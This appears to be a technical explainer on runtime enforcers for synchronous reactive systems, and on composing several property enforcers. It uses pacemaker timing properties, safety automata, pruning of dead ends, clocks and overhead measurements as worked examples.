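# Enforcing several properties at runtime in synchronous reactive systems by composing enforcers

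## What a synchronous runtime enforcer is, and why several properties make the task harder

Runtime enforcement makes a running system obey a stated property. An enforcer sits between a program and its environment, observes the signals that pass between them, and changes any that would break the property. A synchronous reactive system runs in short repeated steps and never stops, so its enforcer has to correct each step before that step ends. Engineers also tend to have several properties to enforce. The natural plan is to build one enforcer for each and connect them, but it is not obvious that the connected enforcers will still enforce every property.

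### Ticks, events and a pacemaker

A cardiac pacemaker is an example of a synchronous reactive system. It senses the heart's own beats and stimulates the heart when a beat fails to come. Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, describes this exchange with four signals. The inputs AS and VS indicate that the pacemaker has sensed a beat in the atrium (an upper chamber) or the ventricle (a lower one). The outputs AP and VP are the pulses that pace the atrium and the ventricle. In each step, called a tick, the pacemaker reads the inputs, computes, and emits the outputs. Designers of synchronous programs assume that the computation is fast enough to treat the inputs and outputs of a tick as simultaneous. An event is the pair (x, y) of all input values x and all output values y in one tick, and a run of the system is a sequence of events.

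Roop gives five properties that a correctly working pacemaker satisfies. The names in capitals stand for patient-specific limits, counted in ticks.

- P1: AP and VP never occur in the same tick.
- P2: after an atrial event (AS or AP), a ventricular event (VS or VP) follows within AVI ticks.
- P3: after a ventricular event, an atrial event follows within AEI ticks.
- P4: after a ventricular event, the next ventricular event comes only after URI ticks.
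- P5: after a ventricular event, the next ventricular event comes within LRI ticks.

The enforcer treats the program as a black box: it runs the program and reads its outputs but does not use its code. In *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues model the whole program as one function that takes the inputs of a tick and returns the outputs, and their enforcer calls this function exactly once per tick. This approach is useful because verifying the program is not always possible or sufficient. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) point out that complete verification of an autonomous system is often infeasible, and that a system proven correct under its design assumptions can still fail when the environment departs from them. In *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal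 Logic*, Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025) consider some systems with AI-built modules impossible to verify formally. Roop worries about an attacker who reprograms the pacemaker, in which case a proof about the original code is of little use.

Enforcement differs from monitoring (also called runtime verification), which only reports violations. Roop describes a wearable monitor that reads the patient's electrocardiogram and sounds an alarm when a timing property fails. In his example, ventricular beats must be at least 900 time units apart. The monitor registers one beat at time 208 and another at time 451, and returns "false" at 451, when the second beat has already happened. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) identifies the same problem with warnings in general, since an attack can succeed before anyone intervenes. An enforcer for P4 would instead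 set VP to 0 in the tick where the pulse comes too early. In Roop's illustration, with a limit of three ticks, the pacemaker issues four ventricular pulses and only two reach the heart.

### Earlier enforcers halted, edited or waited

The theory of enforcement began in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate a policy. He wrote policies as security automata, which are state machines that read one step at a time. If the automaton has no transition for the next step, the mechanism halts the program. One of his example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. These are properties whose violations happen at a definite moment and cannot be undone, so every prefix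 (initial part) of a good sequence is also good.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave enforcers more power with edit automata, which can suppress a program's action or insert another one. Ligatti and Reddy later pointed out that this model assumes the enforcer can suppress an action and still receive the next one. The model therefore excludes a program that reads an input and prints it, because the program cannot print until the read has returned a result. Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory results automata can transform both the program's actions and the results returned to it but, unlike edit automata, they cannot postpone a decision until they have seen more of the run.

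Other enforcers buffer events. In *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited*, Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2014) place an enforcer between the component that emits events and the one that receives them, and let it delay events. For example, if requests to a server must be at least 5 time units apart and two arrive at times 4 and 5, the enforcer releases the first at time 4 and the second at time 9. Buffering also helps with many co-safety properties. A co-safety property, such as "the user eventually logs in", stays satisfied once it has been satisfied, so an enforcer can hold back all events until then. This approach rests on the paper's explicit assumption that delaying an event does not affect what the emitter does next.

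Halting and waiting are useless in a pacemaker. A halted pacemaker delivers no pulses, which is the failure that P2, P3 and P5 rule out. Schneider considered a rule of the same form as P5, that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds, and concluded that halting cannot enforce it because time goes on after the program stops.

Delaying either inputs or outputs causes problems. If the enforcer delays VS, the program computes its outputs without registering the beat and may pace the heart on top of it. If the enforcer delays VP, the pulse arrives later in the cardiac cycle and the heart's next signals are different, so the assumption about the emitter is false. The enforcer therefore has to edit signals within the tick.

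A synchronous enforcer therefore edits events within the tick and never delays, drops or blocks them. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues define a bidirectional enforcer, which can edit both the program's inputs and its outputs. (Shields, a slightly older kind of enforcer for reactive systems, originally corrected only outputs.) In each tick, the enforcer reads an input x and passes the program an input x′, which may equal x. The program returns an output y, and the enforcer releases an output y′.

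Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* that inputs are harder to enforce than outputs because the environment produces them. A pacemaker's enforcer can replace the reading that the program receives, but it cannot change what the heart did. Designers who write properties about inputs should therefore keep in mind that the enforcer guarantees them only for the edited sequence of pairs (x′, y′).

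### The five requirements

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) first set out the requirements for such an enforcer in a preprint, and kept them in the 2017 SPIN symposium version. They treat a property φ as a set of finite sequences of events, and an enforcer for φ as a function E that maps each finite sequence σ to a finite sequence. Below, σ ⊨ φ means that σ satisfies φ, |σ| is the length of σ, σ ≼ σ′ means that σ is a prefix of σ′, and a dot joins sequences.

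Their example property has inputs A and B and an output R. It requires that A and B never occur together and that B and R never occur together. In a pacemaker, A could stand for AS, B for VS and R for VP, so the second condition would forbid pacing the ventricle in the same tick as a natural beat. The event (01, 1) is a tick in which A is absent and B and R are present. The property forbids (01, 1), (11, 0) and (11, 1), and permits all other events.

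Soundness requires the enforcer's output to satisfy the property: E(σ) ⊨ φ for every σ. An enforcer that releases (01, 1) breaks it.

Monotonicity means that the enforcer cannot take back what it has released. Formally, if σ ≼ σ′, then E(σ) ≼ E(σ′). An enforcer violates this if it releases (10, 1) in the first tick and gives (10, 0) · (01, 0) as its output after the second, because that withdraws a pulse the heart has already received.

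Instantaneity requires the enforcer to output one event for each event it receives, so |E(σ)| = |σ|. An enforcer that receives (11, 0) and outputs nothing until the next tick violates this requirement.

An enforcer is transparent if it leaves an event unchanged whenever appending that event to its previous output satisfies φ. Formally, if E(σ) · (x, y) ⊨ φ, then E(σ · (x, y)) = E(σ) · (x, y). An enforcer that changes (01, 0) into (10, 0) when (01, 0) already satisfies this condition is not transparent.

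Within a tick, causality requires the enforcer to choose x′ from the inputs alone, then run the program on x′, and only then choose y′. This gives E(σ · (x, y)) = E(σ) · (x′, y′), where x′ belongs to the allowed set of inputs after E(σ), and y′ to the allowed set of outputs after E(σ) given x′. An allowed set contains the values that avoid violating the property in its current state. An enforcer would break the required order if the program received 01 and returned R, and the enforcer then changed the input to 10 to make R acceptable. The released pair (10, 1) would satisfy the property, but the program would never have run on the input 10.

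The formula for causality is weaker than its verbal description. Monotonicity and instantaneity already require each new output to be the old one plus a single event, and soundness requires that event to be allowed, so the formula follows from the other requirements. The formula alone does not exclude an enforcer that rewrites the input afterwards. The verbal description also fixes the order of the steps (input, program, output), and any way of combining enforcers has to respect that order.

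Transparency, by contrast, is stronger than it may look. A weaker condition would require only that a sequence pass unchanged if it satisfies φ from beginning to end. Pinisetty and colleagues compare the two on the sequence (10, 1) · (11, 1) · (01, 0). The middle event is forbidden, and the enforcer changes it to (10, 1). The weaker condition would also allow the enforcer to change the last event to (10, 0), since the sequence as received already violated φ. Their own condition forbids this second change because (01, 0) was acceptable after what the enforcer had released, even though the program had made a mistake earlier. Su and colleagues, who work with continuous signals, adopt the weaker condition and add a separate requirement that the edited signal be as close as possible to the original. Requirements differ between papers, and a result about combining enforcers holds only for the requirements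 it assumes.

Soundness and instantaneity also explain why synchronous enforcers deal with safety properties. The output must satisfy φ after every tick, and even before the first one, when it is empty. If a co-safety property holds for the empty sequence, it holds for every sequence and there is nothing to enforce; otherwise, the output violates the requirement before the run begins. Adding a deadline removes this problem by turning the property into a safety property. For example, "a ventricular event eventually follows" is a co-safety property once an atrial beat has occurred, but P2 is a safety property because it requires the event within AVI ticks and is violated as soon as that deadline is missed.

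More than one enforcer can meet the five requirements. Suppose the output so far is (10, 1) · (01, 0) and the next event is (11, 0). The input 11 is forbidden, and the enforcer may replace it with 00, 01 or 10. The requirements include no preference for 10, which changes one signal, over 00, which changes two. Roop lists picking at random and picking the nearest allowed value among the ways to choose.

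### One enforcer per property

Given several properties φ₁, …, φₙ, the aim is to enforce their conjunction φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ. One way is to combine the automata of all the properties and build a single, monolithic enforcer from the result. But engineers have reasons to prefer separate enforcers. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) note that new properties may arise as a system gains capabilities, and each addition means rebuilding a monolithic enforcer. If the old enforcer had been certified, certification would also have to start again. Schneider argued for collections of small policies because a single large one is hard to understand, and added that different components of a system can then enforce different policies.

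An enforcer for several properties can also be much larger than the enforcers for the individual properties. In Roop's hardware versions of the pacemaker enforcers, each of P2 to P5 has 3 states and 5 transitions, and P1 has 2 of each. The enforcer for the conjunction of all five has 17 states and 304 transitions. A model checker verified each small enforcer in under a hundredth of a second and the large one in 12.6 seconds. However, Roop also lists what appears to be a more compact joint policy for the same five properties, with 5 states and 19 transitions, so a designer who writes the joint policy carefully can evidently avoid much of this growth.

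A way of combining enforcers is compositional if it always turns enforcers for individual properties into an enforcer for their conjunction. Schneider showed that halting mechanisms can be combined simply by running them in tandem. Together they enforce the conjunction of their policies, because a halt only cuts a run short, which never violates a safety property.

When an enforcer replaces an output to satisfy one property, the new output may violate another. Suppose a program has two outputs, C and D. One property requires that C and D never occur together, and a second requires that D never occur without C. The program emits both. An enforcer for the first property is allowed to remove C and leave D. An enforcer for the second then receives D alone and is allowed to put C back. The final output again contains both C and D, which violates the first property, even though emitting C alone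 would have satisfied both properties. The same two enforcers would have avoided this violation if they had made other choices.

Sometimes no choice satisfies every property. Ligatti and Reddy give the example of two policies that each require a program to open a different file as its first action. The pacemaker's properties can also conflict if someone sets the limits badly. If AVI ticks have passed since an atrial beat but fewer than URI ticks have passed since the last ventricular event, P2 requires a ventricular event and P4 forbids one. The fault is in the set of properties, so a monolithic enforcer could not correct the tick either.

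When the properties are compatible, the combination should count as correct if the combined function satisfies soundness, monotonicity, instantaneity, transparency and causality with φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ in place of φ. Requiring it to match the monolithic enforcer event for event would be too strict, since two correct monolithic enforcers can differ over whether 11 becomes 01 or 10.

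## Building an enforcer for one property

Pinisetty and colleagues derive an enforcer mechanically from a property. The designer writes the property as a state machine, an algorithm checks whether the property is enforceable, and a short loop then uses the state machine in every tick. They illustrate the steps with a property called S1, which forbids input B from occurring together with either input A or output R.

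### The property as a safety automaton

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine with one violation state, qᵥ. It starts in an initial state q₀ and moves along transitions labeled with events (x, y). A sequence of events satisfies the property if it takes the automaton from q₀ to any state except qᵥ. No transition leads from qᵥ to another state, so a violation is permanent. The automaton must also be deterministic (an event never leads from one state to two different states) and complete (every state has a transition for every event). If a designer's automaton lacks either feature, Pinisetty and colleagues convert it first.

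S1 needs only the states q₀ and qᵥ, because it restricts each tick separately. The three forbidden events, (11, 0), (11, 1) and (01, 1), lead from q₀ to qᵥ, and the other five lead back to q₀.

Causality requires the enforcer to settle the input before the program produces an output, so the enforcer needs a version of the automaton whose labels contain only inputs. Pinisetty and colleagues obtain this input automaton by projecting on inputs, which means deleting the output from every label. In S1, (01, 0) leads back to q₀ and (01, 1) leads to qᵥ, so after the deletion the input 01 leads to both states. The input automaton is therefore nondeterministic even though the original is not. Both states are possible because whether B alone is acceptable depends on whether the program will emit R. The input 11 leads only to qᵥ, because no output could make it acceptable.

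An input is allowed in a state if at least one of its transitions from that state does not lead to qᵥ. Given an input x, an output y is allowed if the event (x, y) does not lead to qᵥ. The sets of allowed inputs and outputs in state q₀ of S1 are as follows.

| Input (A, B) | Is the input allowed? | Allowed outputs (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | yes | 0 or 1 |
| 10 | yes | 0 or 1 |
| 01 | yes | 0 |
| 11 | no | none |

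The enforcer therefore replaces an input only when no output could satisfy the property. It passes 01 to the program and, if the program outputs R, removes R. After the enforcer passes an input, at least one output is always acceptable, because each transition of the input automaton comes from a transition of the original automaton, which had an output on its label.

### Which safety properties are enforceable

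An enforcer that meets all five requirements exists if and only if the automaton has no dead ends, meaning that every state q other than qᵥ has an event (x, y) that leads to a state q′ ≠ qᵥ. S1 meets this condition because five events lead from q₀ back to q₀.

Some safety properties fail the test. Pinisetty and colleagues give an example with one input and one output. Every event leads from q₀ to q₁, and every event leads from q₁ to qᵥ, so the property permits one event of any kind and then nothing more. If the enforcer receives (1, 1) and then (1, 0), it releases (1, 1) in the first tick. In the second tick, every event it could release violates the property, and releasing nothing violates instantaneity. One of Schneider's halting mechanisms could enforce this property by stopping the program after one tick, but a synchronous enforcer has to keep running.

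The proof that the condition is necessary shows why an enforcer cannot avoid a reachable dead end by steering the run elsewhere in time. If a dead end is reachable, some sequence of events leads there without a violation. When the enforcer receives that sequence, transparency (the requirement not to interfere without need) means it must release each event unchanged, so it reaches the dead end too and the property cannot be enforced.

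The remedy is to make the property slightly stricter in advance. Pinisetty and colleagues consider an automaton in which the event (0, 0) leads from q₀ to a state q₁ where every later event is acceptable. The event (1, 1) leads to a dead end q₂, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) lead to qᵥ. They merge q₂ with qᵥ, so that (1, 1) now counts as a violation. An enforcer for the new automaton changes (1, 1) to (0, 0) in the first tick, so the second tick never starts from the dead end.

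Merging one state can create another dead end, so the pruning has to repeat. The algorithm keeps merging states whose transitions all lead to qᵥ with qᵥ until no such states remain. The remaining automaton is then enforceable. If q₀ itself becomes a dead end, the algorithm returns "NONE" because no enforceable part of the property is left. This happens in the two-step example, where the first pass merges q₁ and every event from q₀ then leads to qᵥ. The algorithm always finishes because each merge removes a state.

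An implementer should follow the pseudocode in Pinisetty and colleagues' preprint rather than the summary in the main text, because neither of the summary's two stopping conditions covers an automaton in which only q₀ and qᵥ remain but q₀ still has an acceptable event. S1 already has this form.

Pruning removes only sequences after which a violation would have become unavoidable, so it restricts the original property as little as possible. In the example with q₂, the original property permitted (1, 1) as a first event, but the new enforcer edits it. The enforcer is therefore transparent for the pruned property but not for the one the designer wrote. The same pruning works for several properties once a designer has combined their automata into one.

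### The loop that runs in every tick

The enforcer keeps a tick counter t, which starts at 0, and a current state q, which starts at q₀. In each tick, Pinisetty and colleagues' algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Read the input xₜ from the environment.
2. If xₜ is in the allowed set of q, let x′ₜ = xₜ. Otherwise, choose x′ₜ from the allowed set.
3. Call the program once, with x′ₜ as its input.
4. Read the program's output yₜ.
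5. If the event (x′ₜ, yₜ) leads from q to a state other than qᵥ, let y′ₜ = yₜ. Otherwise, choose y′ₜ from the outputs allowed given x′ₜ.
6. Release the event (x′ₜ, y′ₜ).
7. Move q to the state that (x′ₜ, y′ₜ) leads to, add 1 to t, and wait for the next tick.

Step 5 tests the output against the edited input x′ₜ, which is the input the program responded to. Step 7 likewise advances the automaton on the released event, so the state q summarizes the events released so far and can never be qᵥ. Pinisetty and colleagues prove by induction on the number of ticks that the loop meets all five requirements, with separate cases for ticks in which it edits nothing, only the output, only the input, or both.

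One state is enough for both automata, because projection changes the labels and keeps the states. Keeping two would be risky, because the acceptable inputs can depend on earlier outputs. An earlier form of the loop, in slides that Pinisetty and colleagues prepared for a December 2016 workshop, keeps a separate state for the input automaton and advances it on the input alone. If a property forbids B in the tick after R, and the program emits R on the input 00, the original automaton moves to a state in which B is forbidden. But the input automaton has two transitions on 00, one for the case with R and one for the case without, and the enforcer could follow the wrong one. It would then pass B to the program in the next tick, and every output would violate the property. The enforcer therefore has to choose inputs from the state that records both inputs and outputs.

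For S1, suppose the environment supplies the inputs 10, 11 and 01, and the program answers with R, R and no R.

| Tick | Input received | Input passed on | Program's output | Event released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | (10, 1) |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 | (10, 1) |
| 3 | 01 | 01 | 0 | (01, 0) |

In tick 1, both tests succeed, so the enforcer changes nothing. In tick 2, the input 11 is not in the allowed set {00, 01, 10}, so the enforcer replaces it with 10. The program then outputs R, and the event (10, 1) is acceptable. In tick 3, the input 01 and the absence of R are both allowed.

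The formal definitions treat the received sequence as (10, 1) · (11, 1) · (01, 0). Its second event pairs the environment's input 11 with an output that the program computed from 10. That output might have been different if the enforcer had chosen 01 instead. The sequence the enforcer receives therefore depends partly on its own earlier edits.

Strong transparency forbids changing the third event to (10, 0), and the loop follows this rule. The automaton is in q₀ after tick 2, and both tests in tick 3 depend only on this state and the new event, so the correction in tick 2 doesn't affect them. Under the weaker form of transparency, a single bad tick would let the enforcer make any sound edit for the rest of the run, which could last years in a pacemaker.

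Strong transparency implies the weak form, again by induction. The symposium paper misprints the weak condition as "if E(σ) ⊨ φ, then E(σ) = σ". Soundness makes that premise true for every σ, so the condition would forbid all edits. The slides have the intended premise, σ ⊨ φ.

### Choosing among the permitted edits

Steps 2 and 5 require choosing an allowed value but do not specify how. The simplest method is to pick one at random. Pinisetty and colleagues object that an enforcer for a synchronous program should be deterministic. Such a program always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and adding a random enforcer would remove this guarantee. An engineer who replayed a recorded heart trace might then fail to reproduce a fault. Random choice is also hard to reconcile with the definition of an enforcer as a function, which must assign one output sequence to each input sequence.

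They solve this by making the random choices once, before the system runs, and storing them in two tables. One holds a replacement input for each state, and the other holds a replacement output for each combination of state and input. For S1, the input table has a single entry, say 10 for q₀. In the output table, only the entry for input 01 matters, because 00 and 10 permit every output and 11 never reaches the program.

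A table of this kind is fast and predictable, but its input entries depend only on the state, so the enforcer would replace all the inputs forbidden in a given state with the same value, however different they were. The alternative is to choose the allowed value that differs from the original in the fewest signals. In the slides, Pinisetty and colleagues consider a program with two outputs, R and W, and the rule that B and R never occur together. The program receives B and emits R without W, which is the output 10. The allowed outputs are 00 and 01. The smallest change is to 00, which only removes R, whereas 01 would also switch on W.

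The smallest change is not always unique. The input 11 in S1 differs from both 10 and 01 by one signal, so the enforcer still needs a fixed rule for ties. Roop's version of the smallest-change rule takes the received value as an extra argument, so a precomputed table for it needs more entries.

Making the smallest change to the input and then to the output also does not guarantee the smallest change to the whole event. Suppose that in tick 2 the program would emit R whatever input it received. If the enforcer changes the input from 11 to 10, it can keep R and alters only one signal, whereas if it changes the input to 01, it must also remove R and so alters two. The enforcer cannot compare these results beforehand, because it may call the program only once per tick and must choose the input before the call.

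Counting signals also treats them as equally important, which they seldom are. Dropping a sensed ventricular beat and dropping a sensed atrial beat each change one signal, but the pacemaker may respond to them quite differently. PRETgroup's *easy-rte*, a later tool that generates enforcers from text policies, therefore lets the designer specify the edit. One of its examples is a robot on a square table whose coordinates run from −10 to 10. The motors accept only the commands −1, 0 and 1 in each direction. The tool derives the replacement −1 by itself for commands below −1. The designer uses the keyword "recover" to specify 0 as the replacement for a command that would carry the robot over the edge.

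The documentation recommends checking the automatic edits because "the tool is not perfect". Edits written by hand can be wrong too, so the tool generates a test file for a model checker, a program that examines all possible cases. The model checker checks that the enforcer cannot enter a violation state for any values of the inputs, the outputs and the enforcer's internal state.

### Why two one-directional enforcers cannot enforce S1

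Pinisetty and colleagues remark that two separate enforcers, one that reads and edits only inputs and one that reads and edits only outputs, cannot enforce S1, although this design seems simpler. They give no proof, but there is a short one that uses only the first tick.

The event (01, 0) satisfies S1, so transparency requires the input enforcer to pass 01. The event (10, 1) also satisfies S1, so transparency requires the output enforcer to pass R. If the environment supplies 01 and the program outputs R, each enforcer receives a value it must pass, and together they release (01, 1), which violates S1. The enforcers could prevent this only by always removing B or always removing R, and either policy would edit events that already satisfy S1.

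Only the rule about B and R causes trouble, because it relates an input to an output. An input enforcer by itself can handle the rule about A and B. For B and R, the component that edits outputs has to know which input the program received. In the slides, Pinisetty and colleagues write their enforcer as two functions, but the output function takes the edited inputs as an argument. The input function gets information about earlier outputs from the state.

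### The cost in running time

Pinisetty and colleagues implemented the method for SCCharts, a graphical state-machine language for safety-critical systems. Their compiler turns a safety automaton into an enforcer with three parts that run in a fixed order: the first edits the inputs, the second calls the program, and the third edits the outputs. The order matters because the program and the output editor both write to the same output variable. According to the preprint, this could count as a race in another language, but in SCCharts the editor always writes last.

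To measure the overhead, they ran each model with and without an enforcer on an embedded board with a 1 GHz dual-core ARM Cortex-A7 processor. Every figure is a mean over 5 runs of 1,000 ticks. The inputs were randomly generated, except in the last test, where a model of a faulty heart supplied them. The "null" program is empty and has no properties to enforce, so its overhead comes only from the extra function call.

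| Model | Lines in the program's tick function | Properties | Without enforcer (µs) | With enforcer (µs) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0.654 | 0.752 | 15.0% |
| ABRO | 23 | 1 | 1.208 | 1.565 | 29.6% |
| ABO | 28 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.368 | 37.1% |
| Reactor | 32 | 2 | 1.587 | 2.137 | 34.6% |
| Faulty heart | 43 | 2 | 1.346 | 1.869 | 38.9% |
| Simple heart | 76 | 2 | 2.175 | 2.825 | 29.9% |
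| Traffic light | 171 | 3 | 4.039 | 4.707 | 16.5% |
| Pacemaker | 271 | 2 | 7.302 | 8.318 | 13.9% |
| Pacemaker with faulty heart | 314 | 2 | 9.195 | 10.306 | 12.1% |

The relative overhead ranges from about 12% to 39%. Starting with the faulty heart model, it falls steadily as programs grow. For the pacemaker with the faulty heart, the enforcer adds 1.1 microseconds per tick, which is negligible compared with the hundreds of milliseconds between heartbeats.

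The percentage overhead falls because the programs' own running time grows faster than the time added by enforcement. Pinisetty and colleagues attribute the fall to the constant time taken by the function call, but that can be only part of the explanation. The call takes about 0.1 microseconds in the null test, whereas the total added time rises from 0.36 microseconds for ABRO to 1.11 microseconds for the largest model. The added time does not simply follow the length of the enforcer either. The pacemaker's 35-line enforcer adds about 1.0 microseconds, while the simple heart's 40-line enforcer adds 0.65 microseconds.

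The measurements are also means, so they don't show whether the slowest tick will finish in time, as a synchronous system requires. Moreover, the enforced properties were easy. In the pacemaker tests, one forbids simultaneous atrial and ventricular inputs and the other forbids pacing both chambers at once. Neither relates an input to an output or one tick to another, whereas the pacemaker's deadlines, such as P2, need automata that count ticks.

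### What editing an input does not change

The most serious objection to this kind of enforcer is that it can change inputs. Soundness guarantees only that the edited input-output pairs (x′, y′) satisfy the property, and when x′ differs from x, those pairs may not describe what happened.

Tick 2 of the example shows why this can matter. Let A be a sensed atrial beat, B a sensed ventricular beat and R a pulse to the ventricle, and suppose both beats really occurred. The enforcer removes B from the input. The program receives only the atrial beat and paces the ventricle, and the enforcer releases the pulse because (10, 1) satisfies S1. In the patient, the pulse coincides with a natural ventricular beat, which the second half of S1 was written to prevent. An enforcer that removed A instead would also be sound by definition, but it would have compared the pulse with the input 01 and suppressed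 it.

Aceto and colleagues point out the same gap in a setting where systems exchange messages. A monitor can accept and discard a message that the system was not ready for, but from the environment's side the message has still arrived. Their monitors can also block a message by hiding the port it would arrive on. A synchronous enforcer cannot block an input this way, because it must read a value for every input in every tick.

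Editing inputs makes most sense when the reading may be false. Pinisetty and colleagues justify it in their preprint by noting that a system may have several sensors, some of which may fail or come under attack. If A and B cannot physically occur together, the input 11 proves that at least one reading is wrong. Replacing this input protects the program from a combination that its designers may never have considered. The replacement may still be inaccurate, because the property does not identify which reading is wrong and the enforcer may discard the correct one.

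Another good case is an input that is a request rather than a measurement. In PRETgroup's robot example, one input is the position someone wants the robot to go to. If this position is off the table, the enforcer replaces it with one on the table. A request affects the world only through the controller, so changing it before it reaches the controller removes the danger completely.

The same policy also makes the enforcer edit the robot's sensed position, and the objection applies fully to this edit. The policy requires that the controller never receive a position off the table. Suppose the robot has slid to coordinate 12 and the enforcer reports 10. If the requested position is also 10, the controller issues the command 0 because the robot appears to be there already. The enforcer checks this command against the reported position and accepts it. Every released event satisfies the policy,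 but the robot remains off the table. A controller with the true reading might have driven it back.

A designer can avoid the problem by having the enforcer leave measurements unchanged. In Sarwar and colleagues' framework, the enforcer reads the environment but corrects only the controller's commands. Their test case is a car that must stay more than 10 meters behind the car in front. When the controller issues a command to accelerate at a distance of 79 meters, the enforcer suppresses it based on the measured distance and speed. Because the enforcer does not alter these measurements, its guarantee applies to the actual distance, provided that the sensors and the model of the car's motion are accurate.

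Fewer properties are enforceable when the enforcer may not edit inputs. *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* treats the general problem for events that an enforcer can neither delay nor intercept, and *GREP*, a tool for such properties, uses game theory to construct the enforcers. A game is a natural model because the environment chooses some moves and the enforcer must be able to respond to each. For a synchronous enforcer that may not edit inputs, a state is safe only if every input has some output that leads to another safe state. The condition is much weaker for a bidirectional enforcer, which needs only one event per state that leads to another safe state.

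Under the stricter condition, S1 is not enforceable, because the input 11 violates it whatever the program does. The rule about B and R is still enforceable by itself, because the enforcer can remove R whenever the input contains B. A designer can therefore apply the stricter condition to measured inputs to find out which parts of a property an enforcer can guarantee in the world and which parts it can guarantee only for the inputs the program receives.

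For S1, a designer could keep both rules but compare R with the original reading of B instead of the edited one. The enforcer would then suppress the pulse in tick 2 even after removing B from the program's input. This is the better choice if the sensor for B is reliable, but if the sensor reports beats that never happened, the check would withhold pulses that the patient needs.

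## Enforcing timed and real-valued properties

S1 restricts each tick separately, and its signals are either present or absent. Many requirements do not fit this form, such as those involving a pacemaker's deadlines, the level of a water tank, or the distance between two cars, which changes even between ticks. A plain safety automaton could encode a deadline with one state for each tick of waiting, but a limit of 1,000 ticks would need about 1,000 states. Formalisms that add clocks, numbers or continuous time express more requirements, but they make it harder to tell whether the enforcer will always have an acceptable edit.

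### Clocks that count ticks

A discrete timed automaton is a safety automaton with integer variables, called clocks, that increase by 1 in every tick. A transition can reset clocks to 0 and can have a guard, a condition such as v < 3 on a clock v. Roop takes this formalism from *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2017 paper by Pinisetty and colleagues, and uses it to write the pacemaker properties. Properties P1 to P5 each need one clock, except P1, which needs none.

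P4 keeps ventricular events at least URI ticks apart. Its automaton has two locations besides the violation location. It stays in the first until a ventricular event (VS or VP) occurs, then resets v to 0 and moves to the second. There, a pulse (VP) violates the property if v < URI. A pulse when v ≥ URI, or a natural beat (VS) at any time, resets v. Suppose URI is 3 and the program issues four pulses in seven ticks.

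| Tick | VS | VP from program | v when tested | VP released | v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The enforcer removes the pulse in tick 1 because only one tick has passed since the previous pulse. The automaton advances on released events, so the removed pulse does not reset the clock. If it did, v would be 2 in tick 3 and the enforcer would remove that pulse too. A program that issued a pulse every two ticks would then never pace the heart after its first pulse. In tick 6, three ticks have passed since the last released pulse, but the natural beat in tick 5 has reset the clock.

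Roop words P4 in two ways. His general list requires the next ventricular event to wait, but his example trace restricts only VP. Under the first wording, the natural beat in tick 5 comes too early, so the enforcer would delete it from the program's input. The clock would then not reset, v would reach 3 in tick 6, and the enforcer would release a pulse one tick after a real beat. Restricting only VP avoids this.

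If the program issues no further pulse after a removal, P4 does not add one, and the patient depends on P5. An enforcer for P5 adds a pulse when the last permitted tick arrives with neither VS nor VP.

### Dead ends that depend on the clock

When a property uses clocks, a state consists of a location and the values of all clocks. The property is enforceable only if every state that the enforcer can reach has an event that avoids a violation. Checking only the locations can miss a state that has no such event.

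The policy AB5, from *Mitigation of Cyber-physical Attacks in Industry 4.0 using Secure Function Blocks* (Wu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem. Its input A and output B must alternate, starting with A, and never coincide. B must also follow A within 5 ticks. After A, the automaton enters a waiting location with v = 0. While v < 5, it may keep waiting or accept B. Once v reaches 5, every event is a violation.

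B leads out of the waiting location, but if the enforcer lets the program wait when v is 4, v will be 5 in the next tick and no event will be acceptable. The state with v = 4 is a dead end, and pruning it amounts to changing the guard on waiting from v < 5 to v < 4. Wu and colleagues instead avoid it with an enforcer that tests whether an event leaves some path to an accepting location, so it adds B when v is 4.

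That is the fourth tick after A, although the policy specifies five. The difference arises because, in Wu and colleagues' definition, the clocks increase before the guards are tested. A designer should therefore check a deadline on a short trace before trusting its guard.

Pruning still terminates for automata of this kind. Once a clock exceeds the largest number in any guard, its exact value no longer matters, so the algorithm examines only finitely many cases. For P4 with URI = 3, it only needs to consider the clock values 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more".

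### Rounding time to ticks

A cardiologist sets limits in milliseconds, but the enforcer uses limits in ticks. The conversion introduces an error of up to one tick for a sensed event, because the program registers the event only at the next tick.

Suppose a tick lasts 10 milliseconds and AVI, the longest permitted wait for a ventricular event after an atrial one, is 150 milliseconds. If the atrium beats 1 millisecond after a tick, the program registers the beat at the next tick, 9 milliseconds late. A pulse 15 ticks later comes 159 milliseconds after the beat, which exceeds AVI but satisfies the property when the delay is counted in ticks. A limit of 14 ticks keeps the true delay below 150 milliseconds.

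For a minimum gap such as URI, the same error is safe, because registering a natural beat late makes the true gap between that beat and the next pulse longer than the measured one. The designer only has to round the limit up to a whole number of ticks.

Shorter ticks reduce the error but leave less time for the program and the enforcer. However, checking a clock takes little time. In Roop's hardware versions, the enforcer for P1 adds 8 nanoseconds, and the enforcers for P2 to P5 add 90 to 120 nanoseconds each.

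Clocks also add to the overhead of combining properties. Roop's combined automaton for all five properties needs four clocks, whereas his compact joint policy needs only two. P3, P4 and P5 all measure time from the last ventricular event, so they can share one clock, and P2 uses the other. Taking the product of separate automata does not merge these clocks automatically.

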